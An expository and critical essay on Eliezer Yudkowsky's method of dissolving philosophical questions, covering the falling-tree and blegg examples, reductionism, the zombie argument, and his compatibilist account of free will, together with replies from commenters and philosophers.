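# Dissolving Philosophical Questions: Yudkowsky on Free Will and Reductionism

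## The falling tree and the standard for a finished answer (February and March 2008)

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "dissolving a philosophical question" to mean explaining step by step how the mind produces the feeling that there is a question, until no such feeling remains. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published his essays on dissolving questions on the blog Overcoming Bias and later moved them to LessWrong, a discussion site he founded. His first worked example is the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it.

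"Sound" can mean vibrations in the air or an experience in somebody's head. Many people who think about the puzzle for a while conclude that the tree produces the vibrations but not the experience, and that any remaining disagreement is about a word. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion and then asks why people get into the argument at all. He borrows the approach from research on heuristics and biases, in which psychologists study mistakes of judgement to learn about the mind. He treats the argument over the tree as a mistake of this kind and asks what sort of mind would make it.

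### Bleggs, rubes and the unit left over

His model comes from an imaginary factory he had described a little earlier in *Disguised Queries* (2008). A worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue eggs, or "bleggs", and one for red cubes, or "rubes". Bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Susan, the senior sorter, mentions only later that the factory sorts them because bleggs usually contain vanadium ore and rubes usually contain palladium. About 98% of ordinary blue eggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. Among purple eggs, the vanadium share drops to 95%. Nearly all blue eggs also glow faintly in the dark, and those with palladium glow about as often as the rest.

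Whether a worker should call a blue egg with palladium inside it a blegg depends on what the worker wants to know. The answer is no if the worker wants to know which bin it goes in, and yes if the worker wants to know whether it will glow. In each case, "Is it a blegg?" stands in for another question. Once the worker has checked everything and found that the object is blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, that it glows, and that it contains palladium, no other question is left. People may still feel an urge to ask whether it is a blegg, and Yudkowsky sets out to explain that urge.

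He does so with two artificial neural networks from *Neural Categories* (2008). Such a network consists of units, each with a level of activation, and links through which one unit raises or lowers the activation of another. For simplicity he keeps five features of the objects: colour, shape, texture, luminance and interior. Network 1 has a unit for each feature and a link between every pair of units, which makes 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links. Network 2 has the same five units plus a sixth in the centre, which represents the category. Each feature links only to the centre, which makes five links. With N features, Network 1 needs N(N − 1)/2 links and Network 2 needs N, so a hundred features would need 4,950 links in Network 1 and a hundred in Network 2.

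Both networks can predict a feature that nobody has checked yet. In Network 1, activation passes among the units until the pattern settles. Yudkowsky points out that it may oscillate or take a long time to settle, which is dangerous for an animal trying to recognise a tiger. It can also count the same evidence twice, because activating the unit for glowing raises the activation of the unit for vanadium, which then raises the activation of the unit for glowing again. In Network 2, activation runs from the observed features to the centre and out to the unobserved ones in a single step, but the network captures less detail. If red objects never glow, even the furry ones that otherwise resemble bleggs, Network 1 can store that fact as a strong negative link between colour and luminance, which Network 2 lacks.

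Once all five features are fixed at their observed values, nothing in Network 1 remains open, because those values are the network's whole state. Network 2 has a sixth value, that of its central unit, which can't be observed in the object. Yudkowsky calls this unit "dangling". Someone looking at the diagram can see that the unit could be on or off, but he argues that someone whose brain works like Network 2 sees no diagram and simply wonders whether the object is *really* a blegg.

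If each blegg-like feature counts as +1 and each rube-like feature as −1, the central unit can be set to switch on when the weighted sum is positive. The blue egg with palladium scores +1 on four features and −1 on its interior. A sorter who weights the features equally gets 4 − 1 = 3 and calls the object a blegg. A metallurgist might give the interior a weight of 5, get 4 − 5 = −1, and call it a rube. Both know the same facts about the object and differ only in their weights. Observing the object further can't determine those weights, so it will never settle the dispute.

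The tree fits the same pattern. In daily life vibrations and hearing go together, and one category, "sound", covers both. In the deserted forest there are vibrations but nobody hears them. A person can know both facts, and the central unit for "sound" still has no agreed value. Yudkowsky's other case is Pluto. Astronomers know its orbit, shape and mass, yet people still ask whether it is a planet. Some reply that this is only a fight over definitions. Yudkowsky remarks that even this reply belongs to a Network 2 sort of mind, since it concerns how the central unit should be wired. A mind built like Network 1 would see nothing left to ask.

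In *Feel the Meaning* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why the quarrel seems to be about the forest. He adds a direct link from the unit that recognises a spoken word to the central unit of the category. A listener who hears "tiger" needs the concept at once, not a reminder that the word and the concept are separate, so the meaning seems to be a property of the word. In Yudkowsky's imagined dispute, Albert argues that sounds are vibrations because a microphone can store a "sound file" with nobody present, and Barry proposes to look the word up in a dictionary. Each thinks he is reporting a fact. Barry's brain has in effect stored "sound: no" as an attribute of the forest, although the forest has only failed to match Barry's own category. He is treating a feature of his own thinking as a feature of the world, an error the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy.

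### Dissolving a question instead of answering it

On 8 March 2008, in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Yudkowsky turned the example into a method, which he illustrates throughout with free will. His treatment of free will repeatedly uses three terms, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives standard accounts. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot.

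Yudkowsky describes several ways that philosophers respond when asked whether people have free will. The simplest is to weigh the arguments and answer yes or no. More careful philosophers suspect an ambiguity, define "free will" precisely and then ask again. Others conclude that the notion itself is at fault, and argue that it contradicts itself or has no testable consequences. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that these procedures give false results, and he thinks the last one gives the right result for the falling tree, where the two sides expect the same observations. But he objects that none of them explains why people feel that they have free will, or that the tree must either have made a sound or not. Those feelings are facts about human psychology, even after a decisive refutation.

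He is just as impatient with evolutionary explanations that cover why a confusion exists but not how it arises. Someone might propose that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had a more positive outlook and so left more descendants. Or they might propose that people who admitted an argument was meaningless lost status, so humans evolved an instinct to argue over words. Neither story explains how the mind produces the feeling of confusion.

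The falling tree shows why the distinction matters. An instinct to quarrel over words for status would apply to any word, so it doesn't explain why the puzzle needs a *deserted* forest, or why nobody wonders whether a tree makes a sound when it falls on a crowded campsite. On the network account, the confusion starts when features that usually occur together don't, which explains both. An explanation of how a confusion arises therefore lets us predict where it will occur, and it can turn out to be wrong. Merely mentioning the brain doesn't let us make such predictions either. Yudkowsky and Nesov warn in *How An Algorithm Feels*, a short wiki page, that "An algorithm does it!" might as well be magic without a detailed walkthrough.

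Yudkowsky concludes that a thinker who can refute a belief but cannot explain how the brain arrives at it should admit the work is unfinished and keep going. His impression, for which he offers no data, is that at least 20% of a skilled reasoner's real-world effectiveness comes from not stopping too early. He ends the essay by assigning the free will debate as homework.

### Four checks

Eight years later, Yudkowsky named the wider approach in *Executable philosophy* (2016), a wiki page he edited with others. The page concerns philosophical problems in designing machine intelligence, and it opens with two motives. The terms of an analysis should be useful for writing a program, and the work should be fast, because the designers of such machines need adequate answers within years or decades and philosophers have often taken centuries. To save time, Yudkowsky treats reductionism as settled.

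He uses chess to illustrate what the first motive rules out. A twenty-page paper that explains a "good" move as one that is "better" than the alternatives doesn't help anyone write a program that plays chess, because the programmer still has no way to compute "better". He also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a programmer works out how to measure control of the centre of the board and then claims that this is all there is to a good move. The resulting program runs, but it leaves out most of what makes a move good.

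Together the 2008 essay and the 2016 page yield four checks on a proposed dissolution:

1. It explains every intuition in the dispute by steps that are not themselves confusing.
2. No dissatisfaction lingers afterwards.
3. One could write a program that would be confused in the same way.
4. It leaves out nothing of interest.

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky demands unconfusing steps and warns about lingering dissatisfaction, wanting even a vague unease to give "as much warning as a shout". The program and the worry about omissions come from the list of questions that closes the 2016 page. These two are more useful to an outsider, because other people can inspect a program, or notice that an interesting part of the problem has disappeared, without sharing anyone's sense of relief.

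### How well the standard holds up

Yudkowsky's answer to the falling-tree question is his model of a finished answer, so it should pass his own checks, but it does so only in part. He writes that neither network is biologically realistic, calls it a fair guess that the brain is closer to Network 2, and says in *Dissolving the Question* that he is speaking metaphorically. He supports the guess with an argument from efficiency (brains need fast answers from slow neurons) and a thought experiment. Suppose sea-blue objects never glowed, and a few of them came down the belt among a hundred other bleggs. He thinks the worker probably wouldn't notice the pattern, and that a mind like Network 1 would notice it more easily. That is plausible, but he reports no experiment, and Network 2 remains a candidate mechanism that nobody in these essays has measured.

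The diagram also doesn't fully explain the feeling that a question remains. When Network 2 has the five features and fixed weights, its central unit takes a value. A program of this kind would print "blegg" and stop, without any sign of puzzlement. The account in *Feel the Meaning* helps explain the quarrel between Albert and Barry. Two programs with different weights, each recording its verdict as an attribute of the object, would similarly contradict each other, and no observation would settle the matter. But neither program would wonder about anything. To reproduce the leftover question, a programmer would need to add some process that registers the central unit as unsettled and looks for more evidence. Yudkowsky describes the unit as "wanting to know" whether it should fire, but he has not explained the wanting.

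Yudkowsky holds that anyone who has really finished answering a question will know it, so lingering dissatisfaction shows that work remains. But he concedes that someone can feel finished and be wrong, so the absence of dissatisfaction proves little. In the comments on *Dissolving the Question*, a reader who signed as Robin argued that if the feeling of being finished is sometimes false, a person who really is finished should take that into account and be unsure. Yudkowsky replied by comparing this to dreaming. Dreamers don't know that they are dreaming, yet people who are awake know that they are awake, and he offered to bet on it. Robin answered that such a bet would pay out only in waking life, so offering it meant assuming the point in dispute.

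Yudkowsky then wrote that the two feelings differ, but that a person must first have experienced both and must stay on guard. Someone who has mastered classical mechanics, he said, shouldn't be fooled into thinking that they understand string theory, while someone who has never understood any physics easily can be. That is sensible, but it concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because it makes the feeling a guide only for people who have already dissolved a question or two, and are right in thinking so. Another reader suggested a better test for dreaming, which was to pinch the nose shut and try to breathe through it. He could always do it in dreams and never when awake. For confusions, the demand for a program likewise replaces a feeling with a test.

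People also differ in what they feel to begin with. One commenter on *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* had always reacted to the Pluto question as Network 1 would, found the debate close to nonsensical, and so had no lingering dissatisfaction for a theory to remove. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a more awkward case for Yudkowsky. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to people who have measured them and read the explanations. If philosophical intuitions are similar, a correct account could leave them in place. The reasonable reading of the check is that the puzzlement should go away, even if the appearance stays. Yudkowsky hoped for more, that "not even the feeling of a question" would survive.

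The most serious difficulty is that explaining why people ask a question does not show that no facts remain to answer it. According to the 2016 page, the question "What algorithm produces this feeling?" is guaranteed to have an answer, since some process in the brain does produce it. That is right, but this question differs from the original one. A person's hunch that somebody is in the next room also comes from a cognitive algorithm, a procedure that the brain carries out, and a perfect description of it would not reveal whether anybody is there. This does no harm in the tree case, because Yudkowsky began by accepting that there are no facts beyond the vibrations and the experiences. The network explains why people keep asking once they know those facts, but it cannot establish that there are no others. For free will or consciousness, much of the philosophical disagreement is over whether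 there are further facts, so a dissolution needs a separate argument that there are none.

A reader of Arbital's copy of *Executable philosophy* asked what is wrong with defining terms and weighing positions, and how a programmer would translate a question such as "Are there unverifiable truths?" Defining terms does resolve most of the tree puzzle, before any network is introduced.

### Wittgenstein, Carnap and what Yudkowsky adds

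Ludwig Wittgenstein had already written about dissolving philosophical questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, he held in his early work that most such questions are nonsensical rather than false, and that philosophy is an activity of clarifying thoughts. Later he wrote that they should disappear, "dissolved like a lump of sugar in water". *On Wittgenstein’s Comparison of Philosophical Methods to Therapies* (2015) gives the example of asking, without any context, whether an object is composite. Wittgenstein replies that it depends on what one understands by "composite", and he regards this as a rejection of the question. He thought people fall into such questions by misreading their own language, and that the remedy is to bring words back to their everyday use. His goal is close to Yudkowsky's, including the idea that a dissolved question no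 longer troubles anyone, but his method is very different. Wittgenstein insisted that new discoveries do not dissolve philosophical problems and that his investigations were not psychological, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a discovery about psychology is what is needed.

The approach of Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, is closer to the one Yudkowsky calls insufficient. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932), he argued that metaphysical sentences only look like statements. He invents the word "teavy" and imagines a speaker who insists that some things are teavy and others are not, but can't give any way to tell which are which. If the speaker protests that he does mean something by the word, Carnap replies that this shows only the psychological fact that the speaker associates images and feelings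 with it. Yudkowsky would begin with that psychological fact, which Carnap does not pursue.

Carnap did, however, trace Martin Heidegger's talk of "the Nothing" to a cause, a fault of grammar. "Rain is outside" permits the further question "What about this rain?", and "Nothing is outside" has the same form, so a speaker slides into asking "What about this Nothing?" This short step-by-step account of how a confusion arises is as good as some of Yudkowsky's. Carnap also explained the metaphysicians' motive, saying that they are expressing an attitude to life and lack the musical talent to do it properly.

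Critics have often accused Yudkowsky of reinventing all this. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) offered bounties for clear precedents but gave up on a full survey, partly because of its size and partly because Yudkowsky openly cites many of his sources, including the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. Reason interviewed the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, who had read LessWrong as a graduate student and saw nothing wildly out of step with his own field. Livengood credits Carnap with an advance over Socrates, who asked what piety is as if it were a thing in the world. Carnap could instead ask how the word "piety" works in a language. Yudkowsky asks about the process in a brain that applies the word. He goes beyond Wittgenstein and Carnap by requiring that somebody describe this process in enough detail to program it before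 the question counts as closed.

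## Reductionism and the levels of description (March and April 2008)

If everything consists of elementary particles, it is hard to say in what sense hands, aircraft and rainbows exist. The particles seem to account for everything that happens, yet anyone can see the wings on an aeroplane. In March 2008 Yudkowsky applied his method to this puzzle, beginning with a procedure for approaching questions that seem impossible to answer.

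### Socks and mirages

*Righting a Wrong Question* proposes replacing "Why is X so?" with "Why do I think X is so?" The idea that time moves forward may be incoherent, but the belief that it does certainly has causes. Yudkowsky's example is his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes this because he sees them, he sees them because light reflected from them reaches his retina, and the light reflects from them because he put them on. The socks are part of the explanation of his belief. When a traveller in the desert mistakes a mirage for a lake, the explanation of the belief includes no lake, so in Yudkowsky's terms it explains the lake *away*.

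This partly answers the worry that we can't learn whether a belief is true by describing how it arises. If the thing believed in caused the belief, a full causal history of the belief will include it. The test isn't conclusive, because a real lake could lie behind the mirage, but the traveller would have no evidence of it.

Yudkowsky also rejects the answer that a person believes X simply because X is true. Each link in the chain must break down into steps that are not confusing, such as photons striking a retina. One commenter pointed out that the sock example skips a link. The visual cortex has to recognise a sock at any angle, in any colour and with holes in it, and the commenter doubted that anybody understood how.

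### The biased coin

*Probability is in the Mind* contains Yudkowsky's clearest example of the mind projection fallacy. You toss a coin and cover it with your hand. You know that the coin is biased, but not in which direction or by how much. A frequentist defines probability as how often something happens in the long run, and so won't say that heads has a probability of 50%, since that is the one value this coin can't have. A Bayesian uses probability to measure what somebody knows, and so says 50%.

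Suppose the coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and you have no reason to favour one possibility. Your probability for heads is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A bias of any other size gives the same result if you have no information about its direction. So 50% is the right number to plan with, although nothing in the coin corresponds to it. A robot that sees well and understands physics might watch the toss and predict the result with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky denies that either number is the real probability, because each describes only what one observer knows.

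He shows how the same mistake produces a small paradox. A player draws two cards from a set of four: the ace and two of spades, and the ace and two of hearts. Six hands are possible. If you ask whether she has at least one ace and she says yes, that excludes only the pair of twos, so the probability that she has both aces is 1/5. If you ask instead whether she has the ace of spades and she says yes, three hands remain and the probability is 1/3. For the ace of hearts it is also 1/3. Yet anyone with an ace must have one of those two. This seems paradoxical only if you treat the probability as a property of the cards. The answers give you different information because they exclude different hands.

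Several commenters objected that the coin might also have an objective chance of landing heads. In Yudkowsky's own example, the bias is a fact about the coin. According to *Mind Projection* (2018), Jaynes identified the fallacy while criticising the treatment of probability in quantum theory, which is where the case for chance in nature is strongest. The coin example shows that some probabilities are in the mind, not that all of them are, but Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim for his next step.

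### One aircraft and several models

In *Reductionism* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a man who said he had been a Navy gunner. The man insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because objects at that speed obey Newtonian mechanics. Yudkowsky replied that relativity might take too long to compute but would always be more accurate. The man had confused the equations people use to calculate a shell's path with the laws that govern it.

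Physicists apply the same basic laws to a Boeing 747 and to gold nuclei colliding in an accelerator. But a computer model of the 747's aerodynamics may contain nothing that represents a quark. A model built from quarks would take far too long to run, and in 2008 all the computers in the world could not have stored it. Yudkowsky expects that such a model, if it could be run, would predict the flight better than the aerodynamic model does, without explicitly representing wings or lift. An engineer could still work out the position of the wings from the model. The engineer's brain would then hold one representation of the wings and another of the particles, with rules connecting the two. Yudkowsky argues that this feels from the inside like looking at an object that has several levels. Physics itself, as far as anyone can tell, has only the lowest level. He therefore describes reductionism as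 disbelief that the higher levels of our models exist in the world itself.

*Hand vs. Fingers* deals with the feeling that the levels are separate things. Yudkowsky jokes that scientists have measured the forces that the fingers, thumb and palm exert on a cup and found none left over for the hand. Nobody takes this seriously, because picturing a hand involves picturing its fingers. But if a scanner showed the hand as one dot on a screen and the fingers as other dots, its operator could easily imagine the hand's dot drifting away from the rest. Similarly, a program that stores "hand" and "fingers" as unrelated symbols could record that the hand is in the room and the fingers are not, and it would detect no contradiction unless somebody added the rule that the fingers are wherever the hand is. Yudkowsky distinguishes knowing *that* one thing reduces to another from seeing *how* it does, and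 thinks that only seeing how makes them stop seeming separate.

This meets the four checks better than his treatment of the falling tree does. The program with two symbols is crude, but anyone could write it, and it would treat something impossible as possible, which is the mistake that needs explaining.

### The rainbow and the gnomes

John Keats complained in his poem *Lamia* that science would empty the haunted air and the gnomed mine, and unweave the rainbow. The day after *Reductionism*, Yudkowsky replied that this confuses explaining something with explaining it away. Science explained the rainbow as sunlight refracted in raindrops, and the rainbow is still there. It explained the gnomes away, because no gnomes were among the causes of people's belief in them. The socks and the mirage differ in the same way. A hand survives its reduction because our belief in it traces back to fingers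 and a palm, which are the hand. Yudkowsky had some sympathy for people who resent reductionism. He thought that an authority had merely told many of them there were no gnomes, without helping them understand anything in exchange.

One reader fairly objected that whatever people had perceived in the mine was also still there, and that science had removed only their interpretation of it. Whether a thing still exists after science explains it depends on how much of the original description has to be true. A rainbow still counts as a rainbow if it isn't a solid arch, but a draught of cold air doesn't count as a gnome.

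### Six apples that are not on the table

In *Mixed Reference* (December 2012), Yudkowsky explained more carefully how "this aircraft has wings" can be true if only the lowest level is real. He argues that this requires only a rule that sorts arrangements of particles into those that count as an aircraft with wings and those that don't, without any wings in fundamental physics.

His main example is a table with a pile of two apples and a pile of three. The statement that the product of the two numbers is six is true, but there is no six on the table, only five apples. The statement isn't pure mathematics either, because taking an apple away would make it false. To check it, a person has to find the physical stuff that causes the sight of apples, apply a rule for what counts as an apple, count each pile, and multiply according to the axioms of arithmetic. Its truth depends on both physical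 and logical facts. Yudkowsky's "Great Reductionist Thesis" is that everything meaningful can eventually be expressed in this way.

A harder case is "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have." No arrangement of particles in this universe matches that statement directly, because Oswald did shoot Kennedy. Yudkowsky treats it as the result of a calculation on a causal model of what actually happened. The calculation cuts the shooting off from its causes, sets it to "no" and recomputes what follows. The causal model is true or false of the physical world, and the calculation is a matter of logic.

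Yudkowsky regards several reductions as unfinished, including those of conscious experience, the probabilities in quantum mechanics, and naive theories of free will, which add "choices" to physics and logic as an extra ingredient. When readers asked why there should be exactly two ingredients, he answered that these two are crisp and no proposed third one is. One reader replied that nothing he had said so far ruled out a sequel making experience the third. In the discussion, Yudkowsky gave the whole project around a 50% chance of working. He had called reductionism "obviously correct" in 2008, but the 2012 thesis claims considerably more.

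### The thesis and the puzzle

In 2016 Yudkowsky made reductionism a premise, so that the question about anything puzzling is "How can we reduce this?" and never "Should this be reduced?" But his account of the aircraft is not evidence for that premise. It explains why people with limited brains would see several levels in a world that has one, but they would also need separate models in a world where wings had powers of their own. Physics Today's *Physics, reductionism, and the real world*, a reply to a critic named Ellis, similarly argues that we should expect different language at different levels whether or not complete reductionism is true. Its better argument is that no experiment has found a dividing line above which reductionism fails. One of Yudkowsky's commenters complained that he was certain how a quark model of a 747 would perform although nobody can run one. His confidence does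 rest on the success of physics elsewhere, and the essay on the 747 gives no further support for it.

Another objection accepts that there is one set of basic laws but holds that higher-level patterns are part of the world too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Commenters on *Reductionism* made related points. One wrote that something about the world makes it possible to find simple models that work. Another, drawing on the physicist Robert Laughlin, pointed out that the statistical theory of gases hardly changed when physicists began treating atoms as quantum objects instead of hard balls. If the lower-level details make so little difference, the gas laws can't just be a convenience for physicists.

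Yudkowsky can accept most of this. He says himself that the quark model would contain all the facts about lift and wings, though only implicitly. He does deny that the laws of physics include a further cause corresponding to a wing, but Dennett's patterns need no such cause. However, this reply implies that Yudkowsky's slogan, that levels belong to the map and not to the territory, is too strong. The map-maker chooses how coarse a map to draw, but whether a coarse map predicts anything depends on the world. His 2012 account, with its rules for sorting physical states, already comes close to this view.

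A commenter raised a more awkward problem by asking whether, if higher-level things exist only in minds and a mind is a higher-level thing, a cognitive scientist's mind exists only in the cognitive scientist's mind. If we accept that patterns exist in the world, this circularity disappears for thinking and remembering. But many philosophers deny that conscious experience is such a pattern, and Yudkowsky argued against them in April.

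### Zombies

A zombie, in this debate, is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers made the most systematic use of the idea in 1996, against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The argument is that if a world of zombies is logically possible, then all the physical facts together don't settle whether anybody is conscious, so consciousness must be something beyond the physical.

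In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky first argued that being able to imagine zombies doesn't show that they are possible. He had already observed that a person can imagine that 235,757 is prime, although it is 431 × 547. Failing to see a contradiction is weak evidence that there is none, because contradictions can be extremely hard to find even in simple systems of logic. The next day, in *Zombie Responses*, he asked philosophers to use different words for what we can imagine and what is possible.

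His main argument concerns what people say about their own awareness. He thinks zombies are easy to imagine if you picture consciousness as a silent listener who hears our thoughts but does nothing. But a person can notice that they are aware and say aloud, "I am aware," and the listener then seems to have affected their lips. In the zombie world the same lips move for the same physical reasons, and a zombie Chalmers writes the same books about consciousness. Chalmers accepts this, and concludes in his own book that his claims about consciousness can be explained without it. He holds that his beliefs are still justified, because he has the experiences and his zombie twin does not.

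Yudkowsky replies that the physical part of Chalmers, which does all the writing, would then be making claims about consciousness for no valid reason, and they would be true only by a miracle. Even Descartes's theory, in which an immaterial soul moves the body, seems simpler to him. Yudkowsky takes the zombie argument to lead to epiphenomenalism, the doctrine that consciousness exists but has no physical effects. He calls the argument a candidate for "the most deranged idea in all of philosophy".

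The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had found the zombie world strange but had not found a contradiction in it. He also denied that there was any miracle, because on the dualist view a law of nature guarantees that experiences match the physical facts. Such a law would make our claims about consciousness reliable, but it wouldn't give the writer a reason to believe in the law, since the same words would appear without it. The underlying disagreement is over whether a belief must be caused by what it is about, as the belief in the socks was. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this requirement, which Chappell rejects.

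Chalmers replied that Yudkowsky had attacked the wrong thesis. He believes that zombies are logically possible, but he doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism. He thinks the zombie argument leaves three options: epiphenomenalism, a consciousness that acts on matter, or Russellian monism, the view that physics describes what matter does and consciousness belongs to what matter is in itself. Even if Yudkowsky had refuted the first, the other two would remain. Braddock, in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, also took Chalmers to be arguing for epiphenomenalism in his 1996 book.

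Yudkowsky answered that the two theses are either both true or both false. If consciousness helps make a neuron fire, a world without consciousness lacks one of the causes of the firing, so it can't be a complete copy of ours. This argument works fairly well against the view that consciousness pushes matter around, although a dualist can define "physical" more narrowly and accept causal gaps in the zombies' behaviour. It is weaker against Russellian monism, in which consciousness underlies every physical cause and speech about it is no coincidence. Chalmers was right that the original essay argues mainly against epiphenomenalism.

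The essay partly explains how the intuition arises. Yudkowsky compares the silent listener to a black box left by aliens. Someone who finds that the box doesn't boil water or turn lead into gold may conclude that it does nothing, overlooking that it reflects light into their eyes. People test the idea that consciousness has no effects in a similar way, and forget to count their own talk about consciousness as an effect. This mechanism is sketchy, but it predicts that the zombie world will seem less natural once somebody points out the omission.

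But he admits that a second intuition matters more, the conviction that no number of atoms could ever add up to the redness of red. He offers no mechanism for this one. Some philosophers have tried to supply one. Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, defend the idea that the special concepts we use for our own experiences can explain the facts that seem to count against physicalism, while Chalmers argues that any such attempt must fail. Yudkowsky did not claim to have such an explanation. A few days before the zombie essay, he had told Chappell that believing "The mind equals the brain!" would leave someone as confused as before, and that consciousness would stop being mysterious only with "an actual reduction".

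## Free will as the view from inside a planning procedure (June 2008)

Yudkowsky thought he had an actual reduction of free will. He set the problem as homework in March 2008 and published his own answer in a series of essays that June. LessWrong Wiki's *Free will (solution)* lists the essays and advises readers to make a serious attempt at the problem before reading any of them. It describes free will as about as easy as such a problem can be while still looking impossible to some philosophers.

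### The answer of 1997

Yudkowsky had by then been working on the problem for at least eleven years. On 30 January 1997 he sent a short message, *Free will*, to a mailing list. *Free will* argues that people talked about free will long before they knew any physics, so the trouble must come from how they think about causes. When they say that A caused B, they mean that B would not have happened without A. Determinism then seems to relieve them of blame, because they picture the outcome as already written down, with their thoughts adjusted to match it. Yudkowsky concedes that if brains worked like that, the writing would cause a person's misdeeds and nobody could blame the person. But he argues that brains contain no such text. Without your thoughts you would not have acted, so your thoughts caused the act, whether or not physics is deterministic. He concludes that "WE are the writing" even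 if our brains do fix the outcome in advance.

The message is only a start by the standard Yudkowsky later set in *Dissolving the Question*. It explains why determinism feels like coercion, but not why somebody hesitating over a decision feels that several options are open. In 2008 he kept the account of causes and even the slogan, and added a mechanism for that feeling.

### "Me" against "Physics"

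In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a diagram that he thinks people reason with, without having consciously adopted it. It has two causes, "Me" and "Physics", each with an arrow to "Future". On this diagram, if physics alone fixes the future, nothing remains for "Me" to do. Yudkowsky corrects this by putting "Me" inside "Physics". A person's fears, plans and final choice are some of the physical events that bring the future about. This is hard to see because nobody can picture atoms making up a person the way they can picture fingers making up a hand. As a result, few readers find it absurd when a press release says that a brain scan shows your brain choosing instead of you.

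Yudkowsky then goes further than most compatibilists, concluding that control and moral responsibility *require* determinism, or at least patches of it. He suggests the name "Requiredism" for this position. His reason is that choosing, planning and bringing about what you want all depend on lawful connections from the desire to the act and from the act to its result, and these connections would not exist in utter chaos.

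This is a good argument against chaos, but people who reject determinism rarely believe in chaos. A light switch that works 99 times in 100 still gives you control of the light. One commenter suggested that humans might be complex machines that draw on some genuine indeterminism, and complained that Yudkowsky doesn't address this naturalistic kind of libertarianism. (Libertarians here are people who believe that we have free will and that determinism is false.) If a woman has good reasons for taking each of two jobs, and a chance event in her brain tips the balance, she still acts on her own reasons whichever job she takes.

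Yudkowsky comes closest to a reply in *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (2008), where he suggests approximating a quantum-mechanical human as a deterministic machine plus a prerecorded tape of chance results. It is hard to see how reading from a tape would make anybody freer. But the complaint is fair, because he brings in the tape only to set quantum mechanics aside and never discusses the libertarians who think it matters where chance enters.

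### How the present screens off the past

People who accept that they are part of physics may still feel that their decisions come too late to matter, because the state of the universe long ago had already settled the outcome. In *Timeless Control* (2008), Yudkowsky traces this feeling to an imaginary "Determinator" that writes down at 6:00 what you will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether a lamp will be on at 7:02. In this picture, your choice and the lamp have a common cause but neither causes the other, so a different choice would not have affected the lamp.

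Yudkowsky gives two reasons for drawing a chain instead, from past to present to future. Causes in physics act on their immediate surroundings, so the events of 6:00 can reach the lamp only through what happens in between. And nobody can compute the state of the lamp at 7:02 from the state of the world at 6:00 without also computing 7:00, your deliberation included. In such a chain the present "screens off" the past, a term from causal modelling that he uses in the last of the June essays. In symbols:

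P(future | present, past) = P(future | present)

If you knew everything about the present, learning about the past would tell you nothing more about the future. Yudkowsky says that changing the past while holding the present fixed would leave the future the same, but changing the present while holding the past fixed would change the future. If determinism is true, no actual history contains that second change. It is a calculation on a causal model, like the one about Oswald and Kennedy. By that calculation, "If I hadn't dropped the glass, the water wouldn't have spilled" is still true, even though the state of the universe half an hour earlier determined the spill.

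Yudkowsky also answers the worry that nobody can control a future that can't change. You can turn a lamp on between 7:00 and 7:02, but nobody has seen the lamp *at 7:02* change from off to on. For a moment itself to change, there would have to be a second kind of time, and the moments of that time would be just as fixed. So control has to mean determining what happens at a moment, which people do.

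Yudkowsky's last argument compares the future with the past. If you rescue three toddlers from a fire at 6:30, your choice is fixed by 7:30, but nobody withdraws the credit, so he sees no reason why a fixed future should take it away either. An incompatibilist can answer that the choice was still open at 6:30, and that determinism rules out this openness. Yudkowsky has refuted fatalism, the idea that the outcome will be the same whatever you decide, but most incompatibilists don't believe that either.

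### A planner that must consider what it will not do

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) examines the feeling of having options, starting by asking readers to do without the word "could" and its synonyms. Three apples on a table correspond to a state of the world that anyone can check. He asks what state corresponds to there being three apples when there *could* be four. One commenter proposed an ordinary table as an example of "could" and a table wired to a pressure-sensitive detonator as an example of "couldn't". This is a good answer, and it shows that possibility depends partly on how the world is. Yudkowsky looks for the rest of the explanation in the mind, using one of the oldest methods of artificial intelligence.

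A simple planning program has a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. In forward search, it keeps a growing collection of the states it has found a way to reach from the start. If you can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, then Berkeley goes into the collection. When the goal enters the collection, the program has a plan. Yudkowsky calls these states "reachable", and he thinks that from the inside the label feels like "I can get there". The program has to label the actions themselves reachable from the outset, without working out whether it can perform them, because otherwise the search would have nowhere to begin.

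People also rule out whole classes of states at once. Yudkowsky shows three boards of 24 cells each and asks which ones 12 dominoes could cover. If you colour the cells alternately grey and yellow, each domino must cover one of each colour, and only the third board has equal numbers. You can rule out the other two without trying any arrangements. So the mind has a second label, "impossible", and stops searching where that label applies.

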